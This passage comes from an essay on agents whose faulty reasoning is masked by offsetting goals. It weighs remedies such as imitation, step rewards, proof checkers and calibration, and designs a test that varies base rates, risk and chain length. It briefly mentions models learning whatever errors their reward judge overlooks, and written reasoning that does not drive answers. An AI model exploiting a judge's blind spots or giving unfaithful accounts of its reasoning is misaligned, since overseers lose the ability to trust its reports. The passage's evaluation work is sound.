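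Evidence corrects a false belief but not a wrong goal, so if the agent's goal really is to reach the right-hand end, better reasoning will only get it there faster.

### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy for a faulty rule is to replace it. Yu and colleagues chose eight kinds of puzzle on which rewarding answers had left the model's working nearly useless. Before training with rewards, they had the model imitate explanations written by a stronger model. Its accuracy levelled off at about 30% without this step, but reached between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of explanations, and the working became much more important to its answers. Even 64 explanations made a large difference. This remedy requires a person or another model that already knows how to solve the puzzles.

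Rewarding the steps requires only a way to judge them. The gains that Xie and colleagues report are encouraging, but a model trained this way will learn whatever errors its judge consistently overlooks. Yu and colleagues also added their own two measures to the reward, which made the working more important and more complete without reducing accuracy. But neither measure tests whether the working is true, so an answer that follows clearly from a false premise could score well on both.

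Machine-checked proof removes the need for a fallible judge, at least in deduction. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. It would reject affirming the consequent every time, whatever the reasoner believed or wanted. But it doesn't check whether the premises are true or the problem is stated correctly. If the proof about cupcakes had been flawless apart from its definition of the problem, a checker would have accepted it, even though it answered the wrong question. A checker also can't be used to work out how likely rain is when the street is wet, because that depends on how often the lorry comes.

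For questions like that, the designer needs calibration, which means adjusting the agent's probabilities until they match how often it is right. Unlike a compensating goal, an accurate probability is useful for every decision that depends on it. A calibrated agent can still become miscalibrated in a new environment. If only the base rate has changed, Elkan's formula gives the correction once someone finds the new rate. If the meaning of the evidence has changed too, the designer must collect new cases and compare the agent's confidence with the results.

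Where none of these remedies is available, the designer can restrict the agent to conditions in which someone has tested it. Even matched errors are harmless there. This may be wise, since the model studied by Wen and colleagues trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers and showed no improvement on physics problems. But the restriction gives up much of the purpose of reasoning, which is to handle new situations. It also depends on someone noticing when conditions have changed. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, one additional action was enough to make a previously good reward harmful, and a designer might not think of that as a new environment.

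### A test for matched errors

If an agent's errors cancel out on the kind of problem it trained on, testing it on that kind of problem can't reveal them. Finding them requires keeping the agent's goals fixed and changing whatever makes the errors cancel. Three of the faults discussed earlier would each need a different change to reveal them.

| Fault | Goal that offsets it | Change that reveals it |
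|---|---|---|
| Ignoring how common predators are | A weaker fear of predators, set for one base rate | Make predators more common |
| Counting all evidence twice | A stronger fear of predators, set for one level of risk | Make fleeing more tiring |
| Reversing each link in a chain | A wish for the opposite result | Add a link |

Some arithmetic explains the second row. The animal that counted all its evidence twice did well when it treated a predator as 362 units of harm instead of the actual 20. If fleeing does it 4 units of harm instead of 1, it should flee only when the true chance of a predator is above 20%. But if it still treats a predator as 362 units of harm, it will flee whenever the true chance is above about 9.6%.

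The test should vary base rates, levels of risk and chain length both separately and together. An animal that neglects base rates and counts a predator as 3.1 units of harm waits too long when predators become more common and cause four in ten rustles. But if these predators are also less dangerous, so that staying near one does about 4.2 units of harm instead of 20, the animal's threshold happens to be right again. A test that made only the combined change would not reveal the error. Three base rates, three levels of risk and chains of one to four links would give 36 combinations, and the tester could compare the agent's choice in each with the best available one.

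The agent must also have a fair chance to learn what has changed. In one version of the test, the tester would tell it the new base rate. In another, it would have to work out the rate from examples. An agent that failed only the second version would need to get better at gathering information. One that failed both would be neglecting information it already had.

Anyone testing a language model should write new problems, so that the model can't have memorised the answers, and try several families of models, since Shao and colleagues found large differences between them. They should also grade the answer and the reasoning separately. *RetroChessBench* (2026), a set of puzzles in which the solver reconstructs how a chess game went, reports separately whether the final answer is correct and whether the proof is complete. A correct answer with an incomplete proof can earn less than full marks,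 and sound deductions can earn some marks even if the final answer is wrong.

If a model chose well in all 36 combinations but its written steps were often wrong, the tester could stop the written reasoning partway, as Yu and colleagues did, and see whether its answers changed. If they stayed the same, the model was probably not relying on those steps, and the tester would still not know how it had reached its answers.
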